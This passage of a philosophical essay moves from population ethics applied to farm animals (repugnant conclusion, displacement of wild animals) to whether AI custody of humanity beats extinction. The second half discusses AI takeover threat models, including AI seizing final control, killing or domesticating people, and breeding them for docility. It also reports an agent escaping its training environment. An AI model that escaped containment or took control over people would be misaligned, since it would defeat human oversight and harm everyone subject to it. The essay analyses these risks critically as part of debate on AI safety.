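The total rule adds up everyone's welfare, so B is the best of the three. B would be better than A with any number of animals above 200,000. This rule best suits the bargain thesis, because enough extra animals can make up for any fall in their quality of life, provided it stays above zero.

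Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that, for any population of people with wonderful lives, the total rule implies that some vastly larger population would be better, even if everyone in it had a life barely worth living. He called this the repugnant conclusion. Some philosophers accept it. They point out that a life at +0.01 is, by definition, good for whoever lives it, and that people are bad at imagining very large numbers. Most people still find the conclusion hard to accept, but a defender of farming who relies on the total rule has to accept it.

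A is best by a wide margin under the average rule, which divides the total by the number of animals. This rule avoids the repugnant conclusion but has strange results of its own. If 1,000 more animals at +1 joined population A without affecting the others, the average would fall from 2 to 1.5, so their arrival would count as a loss even though they all enjoy their lives. Worse, if all existing animals were at −5, adding more animals at −4 would raise the average, so creating animals that suffer terribly would count as an improvement.

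The critical-level rule sets a threshold above zero and adds up how far each life is above or below it. The economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson applied it to the use of animals in *Pigs and Guinea Pigs* (1992). With a threshold of 0.05, each animal in A contributes 2 − 0.05 = 1.95, and each animal in B contributes 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04. B's total is −40,000, even though its animals have lives worth living.

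Under this rule, a thousand animals in misery at −2 would score 1,000 × (−2.05) = −2,050, which is far better than B. The rule can therefore rank creating a few wretched animals above creating many mildly content ones, which the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named the sadistic conclusion. The rule also does not fully escape Parfit's problem, because a million lives at 0.06, just above the threshold, score 10,000 and beat A. A higher threshold would require those lives to be better, but it would also put more decent lives below it. Arrhenius has since proved that no way of ranking populations can satisfy all of a short list of conditions that most people find obvious.

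Population C is the worst of the three under every rule. Under the total rule, the best and worst results differ by 0.02 per animal, far less than gait scores or preference tests could detect. Anyone who defends farming by its huge numbers must therefore know very precisely how the animals fare, because a small error about each animal is multiplied across the population.

The result also depends on whether one counts lives or time. A place in a shed could house ten broilers in succession for five weeks each, or one hen for most of a year. If every day is equally good for either kind of bird, total welfare is the same. But if the critical-level rule deducts 0.05 per life, it deducts 0.5 for the ten broilers and 0.05 for the hen. Under that version of the rule, keeping fewer animals for longer gives a higher total.

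### The animals that farms displace

Gaverick Matheny and Kai Chan's *Human Diets and Animal Welfare* (2005), a reply to the larder argument, challenged the assumption made so far in this comparison that farming adds animals to the world. They argued that many farm animals probably have lives not worth living, and that others take up land where a significant number of wild animals would have lived. If so, eating meat may reduce the number of animals alive.

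An invented example shows how this could happen. A hectare of pasture supports one steer and 20 small wild mammals and birds. Without grazing, it would support 60 of these wild animals, so the demand for beef adds one animal and removes 40. Suppose the steer's welfare is +2 a year and each wild animal's is *w*. The change in total welfare is 2 − 40*w*. If *w* is +0.1, beef lowers the total by 2. If wild lives are slightly bad, with *w* at −0.1, beef raises the total by 6.

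Carl Shulman pointed out this reversal on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2013). Some animal advocates believe that the suffering of wild animals far exceeds that of farm animals. If they are right, displacing wild animals is a benefit of meat, and spreading veganism could greatly increase suffering. Shulman wanted advocates who believe this and also promote veganism to face the tension in their estimates; he did not conclude that people should eat more beef. EA Forum's *Logic of the larder* reports that some of these advocates, partly for this reason, prefer reforms that don't change what people eat, such as more humane slaughter.

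The answer becomes even less certain if insects count. Reducing Suffering's *How cattle grazing affects insect populations* extends the question to springtails and other tiny animals. Cattle eat plants that would otherwise feed some of these animals, but cattle dung feeds others. A hectare can hold many millions of them, so even if the chance that they can suffer is minute, their total welfare could matter more than that of the steer and all the birds. It is hard to know how to use a calculation that depends so heavily on whether springtails can suffer.

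There is fairly strong evidence that livestock displace wildlife in general, but how much they displace depends on the farm. Machovina (2015) calls livestock the main cause of habitat loss worldwide and reports that pasture expanded more than sixfold, and cropland more than fivefold, in the three centuries to 1990. *Vast extension positive outcomes* (2025) argues that grazing animals can fill the ecological role that wild herds once did, and that cropland is more destructive than pasture. A few cattle on old grassland may displace very little. Broilers eat mostly grain, so feeding them takes up cropland far from their sheds.

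Matheny and Chan also made an argument that holds even if farming adds animals. Buying meat is an expensive way to create happy animals, because the same money and grain could keep far more mice in comfort without slaughtering them. Few people want to fill warehouses with contented mice, which suggests that most meat-eaters who use the larder argument don't want as many happy animals as possible.

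A defender of the bargain can answer that good lives may be a welcome side effect of farming without being its purpose. A farmer whose cattle live well can take some satisfaction in that without having to breed mice to create more good lives. This is a fair reply, but it gives up the idea that large numbers count in the bargain's favour, because it places the value in how each animal lives.

### Eating animals that live well

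Most of the recent defences of eating meat defend only farms where the animals have good lives. In *Food and Farming* (2022), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith agrees with Singer that modern food production causes a huge amount of suffering, but he treats Singer's step from there to vegetarianism as a separate question. The suffering alone does not justify that step, because a reader horrified by broiler sheds could instead buy beef from a good pasture. The main dispute is then whether it is wrong to kill a contented steer, which cannot be settled by measuring its welfare before death.

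Slow Boring's article accepts that the chicken is a Darwinian triumph living in brutal conditions, and argues that many well-treated chickens and cows would be better than none. People in rich countries could afford better treatment, according to the article, since humanity would not starve if eggs cost twice as much. It attributes slow progress to the difficulty of writing a law that makes farmers treat animals well. A government can ban a particular cage, but producers will then look for the next cheapest method.

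These defences apply to few animals today. Our World in Data (2024) cites estimates that 99 percent of livestock in the United States live on factory farms, which leaves perhaps one in a hundred that might qualify.

Raising slower-growing chickens is one way to increase that share, and the extra resources they need are fairly well known. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* compares a current broiler, which reaches 2.2 kilograms in about 35 days, with a bird that would take 56. The slower bird would eat 27 percent more feed energy by slaughter. If people ate the same number of chickens, about 60 percent more would be alive at any one time (56 ÷ 35 = 1.6), and farmers would need more cropland to feed them. The change would clearly be good for the birds if it made their lives worth living, but if it only made bad lives somewhat less bad, each bird would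 endure that life for three more weeks.

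## From livestock to people: whether AI custody beats extinction

How well a kept animal lives depends largely on what its keeper wants from it. Writers on AI have asked whether people could end up in a similar position, with AI systems providing for them and holding final control over them, and whether people should accept this if the alternative is extinction. Samuel Butler had the idea first, but later writers have given different reasons from his for expecting the machines to treat people kindly.

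### From pets to babies

In a 1951 lecture, the mathematician Alan Turing said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, in the way Butler had described in *Erewhon*. In *Life* magazine, Darrach (1970) quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as saying that people might never get control back from computers, that they would then live only as long as the computers let them, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

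The article was mainly about Shaky, a wheeled robot whose computer could store about 7 million bits, or less than a megabyte. Darrach also quoted Minsky as predicting that a machine would match the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky later complained of being misquoted.

Butler had argued that machines would treat people well because they needed people to feed and repair them. Minsky didn't mention any such need in his remark. Pets do well if their owners happen to like them, so people kept as pets would have to hope the machines liked them.

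Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, thinks developers should stop trying to dominate AI and instead give it something like a mother's instincts (Fortune, 2025). He says a mother controlled by her baby is the only model we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said. In a longer version of his remarks, in Contemporary Quotations' *Hinton and AI*, he says that people will be the AI's babies and calls this the only good outcome. In early 2026, TechCentral.ie quoted him as still preferring AI mothers to AI assistants because an assistant can be fired, but "you can't fire your mother".

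### The argument in premises

Put together, these remarks suggest an argument for accepting AI custody:

1. AI systems will come to hold final control over people.
2. Once they do, the only possible outcomes are custody and extinction.
3. Custody is better than extinction.
4. So people should accept custody.

Neither Minsky nor Hinton argued for all of this. Minsky's remark sounds more like a warning than a recommendation, and Hinton wants engineers to build AI that cares about people, which is different from submitting to whatever AI they build.

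The conclusion is also ambiguous about what accepting custody means. If AI systems already had control and offered people food and safety, it would mean not fighting back. For people in 2026, it would mean letting companies build such systems in the hope of being treated well. Someone could reasonably give in to an AI that already had control and still think it reckless to build one.

### Whether AI will hold control

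The claim that AI will hold control is a prediction about systems that people have not yet built. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). This doesn't imply that AI will ever hold control, because people could decide not to build it.

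People are still in charge at the companies that build the most capable systems, although they delegate a great deal. In a September statement reported by Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that people set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems. AI agents did much of the troubleshooting that teams used to do for one another, but a human had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. These figures describe the division of labour in one company in 2026, so they are weak evidence about who would be in control if AI became far more intelligent than people.

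In an interview on 18 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that control could pass to AI by accident or by design. He and the company's president, Greg Brockman, agreed that handing it over would be a "terrible idea" (EconoTimes, *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance*, 2026).

People could also lose control to AI gradually, without an AI ever seizing it. *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About*, a commentary from the Mercatus Center, an American research centre that favours free markets, compares AI with the interstate highways. Highways cut through neighbourhoods and destroyed communities, but so many people now depend on them that even the most damaging are hard to remove. If people come to depend on AI in the same way, they may keep the legal power to shut it off but never be able to use it without doing themselves too much harm. This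 would resemble the domestication of junglefowl, which came for grain and became dependent over many generations.

Predicting that AI will take control can also help make it happen, because people who are convinced that nothing they do will stop it have little reason to fund prevention.

### Whether AI would keep anyone

Yudkowsky and Soares think people who hope for custody are too optimistic. On their book's website, in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, they answer readers who point out that horses survived the car. Some horses stayed useful, and others had owners who loved them, but the horse population fell by more than 80 percent from its peak around 1910. A human decline on that scale would be the worst event in history. Horses would have fared worse if people could have bought artificial ones that were cheaper, more affectionate and more fun to ride.

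From this they infer that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would keep people only if they were useful to it or if it cared about them in particular. They reject the first possibility because the AI could rearrange the matter and energy in human bodies into something that served its purposes better. To be kept for their usefulness, people would have to be worth more to the AI than anything else it could make with the same resources, much as a working horse had to earn more than its feed cost.

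The remaining reason an AI might keep people alive is that it cares about them. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that could collect most of the rest would give up very little by leaving people their planet. Even a slight concern for people might then be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI built in a rush is unlikely to care about people even slightly. Their example of artificial horses also suggests that an AI with a vague liking for human company might be better satisfied by something other than humans. In a 2023 parable that they reprint in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Soares imagines an AI that kills everyone and fills galaxies with puppet shows performed by vaguely human-shaped figures, with nobody watching.

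How likely this is depends on unsettled questions. According to a critical review in Lawfare, these include how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The argument about horses doesn't help answer any of them, since it assumes an AI that has already won and has no reason to care.

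The Mercatus commentary reaches the opposite conclusion, that domestication is far more plausible than extinction. An AI intelligent enough to want to survive would know that it needs people to pay for its servers, replace its cooling fans and repair cables damaged by squirrels. It would also know that millions of people would fight back, by smashing computers or waging guerrilla war from islands and mountains. It would therefore do better to find human champions and reward them.

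This is a good argument about an AI that still depends on people. But Butler expects machines to be kind because they need people to maintain them, and that reason lasts only until machines can do the maintenance. According to the commentary, robots will work in warehouses and as fry cooks, and robots that can do those jobs could probably also replace a computer's fan. The threat of guerrilla war likewise deters only an AI that could lose. An AI might keep people for the decades in which it needs them, but not afterward.

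The commentary does not present domestication as good news either. It predicts that people who comply would live comfortably, with robotaxis and private autonomous aircraft, while felons, dissidents and aggressive protesters, along with their families, would be on lists that bar them from banks, flights and rides. Keepers can therefore treat a population well on average and still treat some of its members very badly.

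In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, argues that AI would not want to enslave or exterminate people. He traces the desire to dominate to natural selection. Animals compete for food and mates, so selection favours those that grab resources and push rivals aside. Language models are instead selected for pleasing people, because developers and users keep the ones they find useful. Heylighen therefore thinks they are more likely to flatter people than to dominate them, and that a model whose power failed would do nothing to restore it.

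On this account, AI is the domestic animal and people are the breeders. The comparison is apt, but the relationship could change. Dogs became what they are because people kept choosing which ones to breed. If AI systems come to train and select their successors, usefulness to people may no longer determine which systems survive.

A common objection is that an AI could do harm without wanting power for its own sake, because almost any goal is easier to reach if the AI has more resources and nobody can switch it off. Heylighen replies that this assumes an agent that searches all possible plans for the one that best serves a fixed goal. No physical computer could do that, since even a chess game of 60 turns, with 30 possible moves at each, has about 4 × 10^88 possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Real intelligence has to begin with a sense of what is relevant,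 and language models get theirs from human writing, which carries human values.

The calculation is correct but proves less than Heylighen wants. People can't search every plan either, yet ambitious people regularly work out that money and allies are useful for almost anything. An AI that learned from human writing could pick up the same shortcut. Some evidence also suggests that AI agents get past restrictions even though nobody selected them for survival. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from its closed training environment. Such an escape shows that a system built to be useful can go where its builders meant it not to, though it doesn't show a wish to rule anyone.

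If Heylighen is right about AI, people face neither custody nor extinction from it. But a small group that controlled a perfectly obedient AI could still use it to dominate everyone else. The argument for custody leaves out this outcome as well.

### Limits on AI as a third option

The simplest objection to a choice between custody and extinction is that people could decline to build the systems that would force that choice on them. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point against those who would hand the future to AI: "There is a third option: Back off". They think humanity should build superintelligence someday, after learning much more about how to do it well.

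By late 2026 the companies building frontier AI were also discussing limits. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI, Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

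*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a warning that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". So OpenAI's leaders, at least in their public position, reject AI custody even when the AI is aligned.

On the same day, Dario Amodei, head of the rival company Anthropic, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. It also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve later ones.

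These steps are small, and larger ones may not follow. Constantin notes that OpenAI's proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on learning technology, called the post a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The companies also doubt that any of them can slow down alone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who want governments, rivals or outside institutions to restrain the whole field.

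The Mercatus commentary objects that a pause would bind only commercial and consumer AI, because armies and intelligence agencies would carry on. It notes that American forces have flown drones weighing over three tons for twenty years, while in 2023 a Walmart grocery drone in Florida needed two licensed operators and could fly no further than a mile. This is a serious objection to a pause that exempts governments. It is weaker against a limit on the total computation anyone may use to train a single model, because the largest training runs need huge numbers of specialized chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide.

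If limits are possible, AI custody and extinction are not the only options, even if the limits are unlikely to succeed. The chance that they would work then becomes part of the decision.

### Sparrow on kind masters

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that even if an AI looked after people well, the result would be a disaster, because people would be slaves. Much research on AI risk tries to ensure that a superintelligence will be friendly, but Sparrow thinks friendliness would not solve the problem that Minsky's remark describes.

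The argument uses Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom. For Pettit, one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the powerful party to consider the interests and opinions of those affected. A dog with a kind owner may be free to go anywhere in the house, but only as long as the owner allows it.

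A government also interferes with people, for instance by taxing them. Pettit holds that this is compatible with freedom if citizens can contest its decisions and if it has to give way when it fails to convince them. Their last resort is to overthrow it. An AI might consult people about everything and usually follow their wishes, but Sparrow points out that a superintelligence, as writers on the subject usually imagine it, could defeat any attempt to limit its power. People could then argue with such an AI but could not force it to give way.

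Sparrow argues that even an AI guaranteed never to want to harm anyone would have people at its mercy, because it could harm them if it wanted to. To preserve freedom, its makers would have to make it incapable of acting against human interests. Sparrow doubts that they could do this to a superintelligence, or that an AI limited in this way would still count as an agent. The limit would also be dangerous, since an AI whose idea of human interests could never change might keep enforcing a mistaken one.

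He also expects domination to change how people behave. Pettit says that citizens of a free society can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. People who knew they lived at an AI's discretion would try to please it, as dogs try to please whoever feeds them, and would find it hard to make long-term plans.

Hinton's comparison with mothers is open to this objection. If the worry is that people might foolishly dismiss an AI that protects them, it is reassuring that you can't fire your mother, but that is exactly what Sparrow objects to. Nobody thinks a baby is oppressed because its mother decides when it sleeps. But babies grow up, and until then relatives, doctors and courts can step in if the mother is cruel. An adult who remained under a mother's absolute authority until death would be much worse off, however loving she was.

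Unused power may not be as bad as Sparrow thinks. The leaders of a few nuclear-armed states could kill a large share of humanity within hours. Most people regard this as dangerous, but they do not think of themselves as those leaders' slaves. Sparrow could answer that the leaders face rivals, generals and voters, and don't control the daily lives of people abroad, while an AI with final control would face no such limits. Even so, the example suggests that being subject to unused power can be a serious loss without being the worst thing that can happen to someone.

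### The happy pet and the dead person

A defender of custody can reply that being a happy pet is better than being dead. Many people already depend on others for food, money or daily care, and their lives are plainly valuable. If engineers could make an AI care about people enough to keep them as pets, but no more than that, it would be perverse to prefer an AI that killed everybody.

This is right, but it doesn't refute Sparrow, because he compares custody with freedom and the reply compares it with death. If a slave ship rescues a drowning man, he is better off than if he had died, but he is still a slave. Custody can be better than extinction and still worse than freedom. Sparrow allows that people might in some circumstances be right to agree to become an AI's pets, but he insists that they should see the prospect as a threat rather than a promise.

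The reply has more force against someone who says a life under domination is worth nothing. Sparrow's argument doesn't show that such a life is worthless, and the lives of enslaved people are evidence against it, since many loved their families and fought hard to stay alive. A person may choose to die rather than submit, but that is no reason to make the same choice for eight billion others, including children.

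It also matters who created the danger. If the slave ship had rammed the man's boat, its captain could hardly claim credit for rescuing him. A company whose AI threatened everyone with extinction would deserve no more gratitude than the captain if the AI then kept people in custody instead of killing them. Custody would be better than extinction but worse than the life people had before.

### When the gamble on custody is worth taking

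People can choose to give up control to an AI, but they find out only afterwards whether its custody is good. The numbers below are invented only to show how the decision depends on the odds.

Let extinction score 0, a free human future 100, good custody 40 and bad custody −200. Bad custody scores far below extinction because the keeper could prolong lives that are not worth living, as people do with some farm animals. If *p* is the chance that custody turns out to be good, its expected value is

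40*p* − 200(1 − *p*) = 240*p* − 200.

This is positive only if *p* is more than 200/240, or about 83 percent. Below that, extinction is better than the gamble, even though good custody is better than extinction.

The same formula shows when resistance would be better, which could mean fighting an AI or enforcing limits before anyone builds it. If resistance either keeps people free or ends in extinction, its expected value is 100 times the chance that people stay free.

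| Chance that custody is good | Expected value of custody | Resisting is better if its chance of freedom is above |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | −8 | 0% (better even with no chance) |
| 90% | 16 | 16% |
| 95% | 28 | 28% |
| 100% | 40 | 40% |

If the AI has a 95 percent chance of being kind, for example, custody is worth 28 on a scale where extinction is 0 and freedom is 100. Resisting is then better if it has more than a 28 percent chance of keeping people free, even though failure would kill everyone. Someone could therefore be almost certain that the AI would be kind and still be right to resist it with a one-in-three chance of success.

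The results are sensitive to the scores. If bad custody were scored at −50, custody would beat extinction at any *p* above 56 percent. Sparrow's argument about domination can be included by lowering the score for good custody. If domination is so great a loss that good custody is worth only 10, the threshold rises from 83 to 95 percent, although good custody is still better than extinction.

An AI that defeated human resistance might also punish people or lock them up more tightly. A 10 percent chance of such bad custody would take 20 points off the value of resisting, which would then need a 48 percent chance of freedom to beat surrender's 28 points. Surrender is risky too, because an AI that accepts it may still kill people later. A one-in-five chance of that would cut the 28 points to about 22.

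The hardest number to justify is *p*. Humans' treatment of animals gives little support for a figure as high as 95 percent, since most farm animals in rich countries live on factory farms. Pet dogs are a more encouraging example, but both cases are evidence about human keepers. An AI might have neither a farmer's reasons to confine its animals nor a dog owner's affection for them.

### Where the comparison with livestock breaks down

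The larder argument compares a calf's life with never having lived, but people alive now would lose their remaining years if AI killed them. Salt's puzzle about comparing life with non-existence therefore doesn't arise, and an AI that spared them would leave them better off than one that killed them. In this respect custody is easier to defend than farming. Subtracting the lost years from extinction's score of 0 would count them twice, because the gap between 0 and 100 already includes them. A painful or terrifying death would be a separate reason for a lower score.

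The advantage lasts for one lifetime, because children born in custody would be in the calf's position. Their keeper could say they owed their lives to the arrangement, and they could reply, as Salt's pig did, that they had never agreed to it.

Unlike aurochs, people can also understand the arrangement beforehand. They can refuse it, demand conditions or agree among themselves not to build an AI that would keep them. This removes one of the main obstacles to calling domestication a contract. Another remains, because once the AI had final control, it could ignore the contract and people could neither enforce it nor leave, which would make the contract worth little. Any bargaining power people have comes before then, so the time to refuse is while they can still do so without losing much, even for someone who would sensibly submit later.

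Butler's machines needed human mechanics, and the beings from space in Palmer's example wanted human fat. An AI might need nothing from people. It would then have no reason to work or eat them, which removes the motives behind the worst treatment of animals, but it would also have no reason to keep many of them. Cattle and chickens multiplied because people wanted what they produced. An AI that kept humans out of curiosity might be satisfied with a few thousand, so custody wouldn't guarantee even the growth in numbers on which the bargain thesis relies.

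### Selective breeding of people

AI custody would most closely resemble domestication if an AI later decided which people had children. An internet forum post, *Are we the Wolves now?*, suggests that a superintelligence might reshape people as people reshaped wolves. The AI could select for people who are docile, predictable and calm, or whose bodies need less food. It might also breed separate castes for different kinds of thinking, as people bred some dogs for sight and others for smell.

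For a rough estimate of how fast ordinary breeding could work, suppose that 40 percent of the variation in docility passes from parents to children, and that only the more docile half of each generation has children. Those parents would be about 0.8 standard deviations more docile than average, so their children would be about 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 standard deviations more docile than the previous generation. If nothing slowed the change, after five generations, or roughly 140 years, the average person would be 1.6 standard deviations more docile than today's average, and more docile than about 95 percent of people today. As the post notes, an AI that could edit genes or use artificial wombs wouldn't have to wait so long.

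An AI that no longer needed human labour would have less use for castes, but it would still have a reason to breed people who were easy to look after. That reason could be strongest if the AI was trying to be kind. If it judged its success by how contented people were, it could either improve their lives or breed people who were contented with less, and breeding might well take fewer resources. Egg producers have already done something similar by breeding hens that no longer want to sit on their eggs.

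Some of this might not be bad. The post points out that such people might suffer far less than we do, with no inherited diseases and little fear or anger. Many parents would choose some of these changes for their children. But parents make such choices one family at a time, usually for the child's sake, and a child can grow up to disagree with them. A single keeper could make the same choice for everyone and also remove people's tendency to object.

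Breeding also makes it hard to say what good custody is worth. Suppose people today would rate it 40, and after ten generations of selection the people living in it rate it 90. The later generation may be reporting their happiness accurately, but their rating would be poor evidence that people today should accept custody, because the keeper shaped both the life and the people rating it. Palmer's pig, engineered to be content in a crate, raises the same problem.

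The post ends with the question of whether a few packs would survive in the wild. Wild people would matter because they could show the others what life outside custody was like and perhaps give them somewhere to go. The AI would have to leave them enough land and let people cross in both directions. If many of those who had seen both lives chose to return to the AI's care, that would be much better evidence for custody than the contentment of people who had never known anything else.
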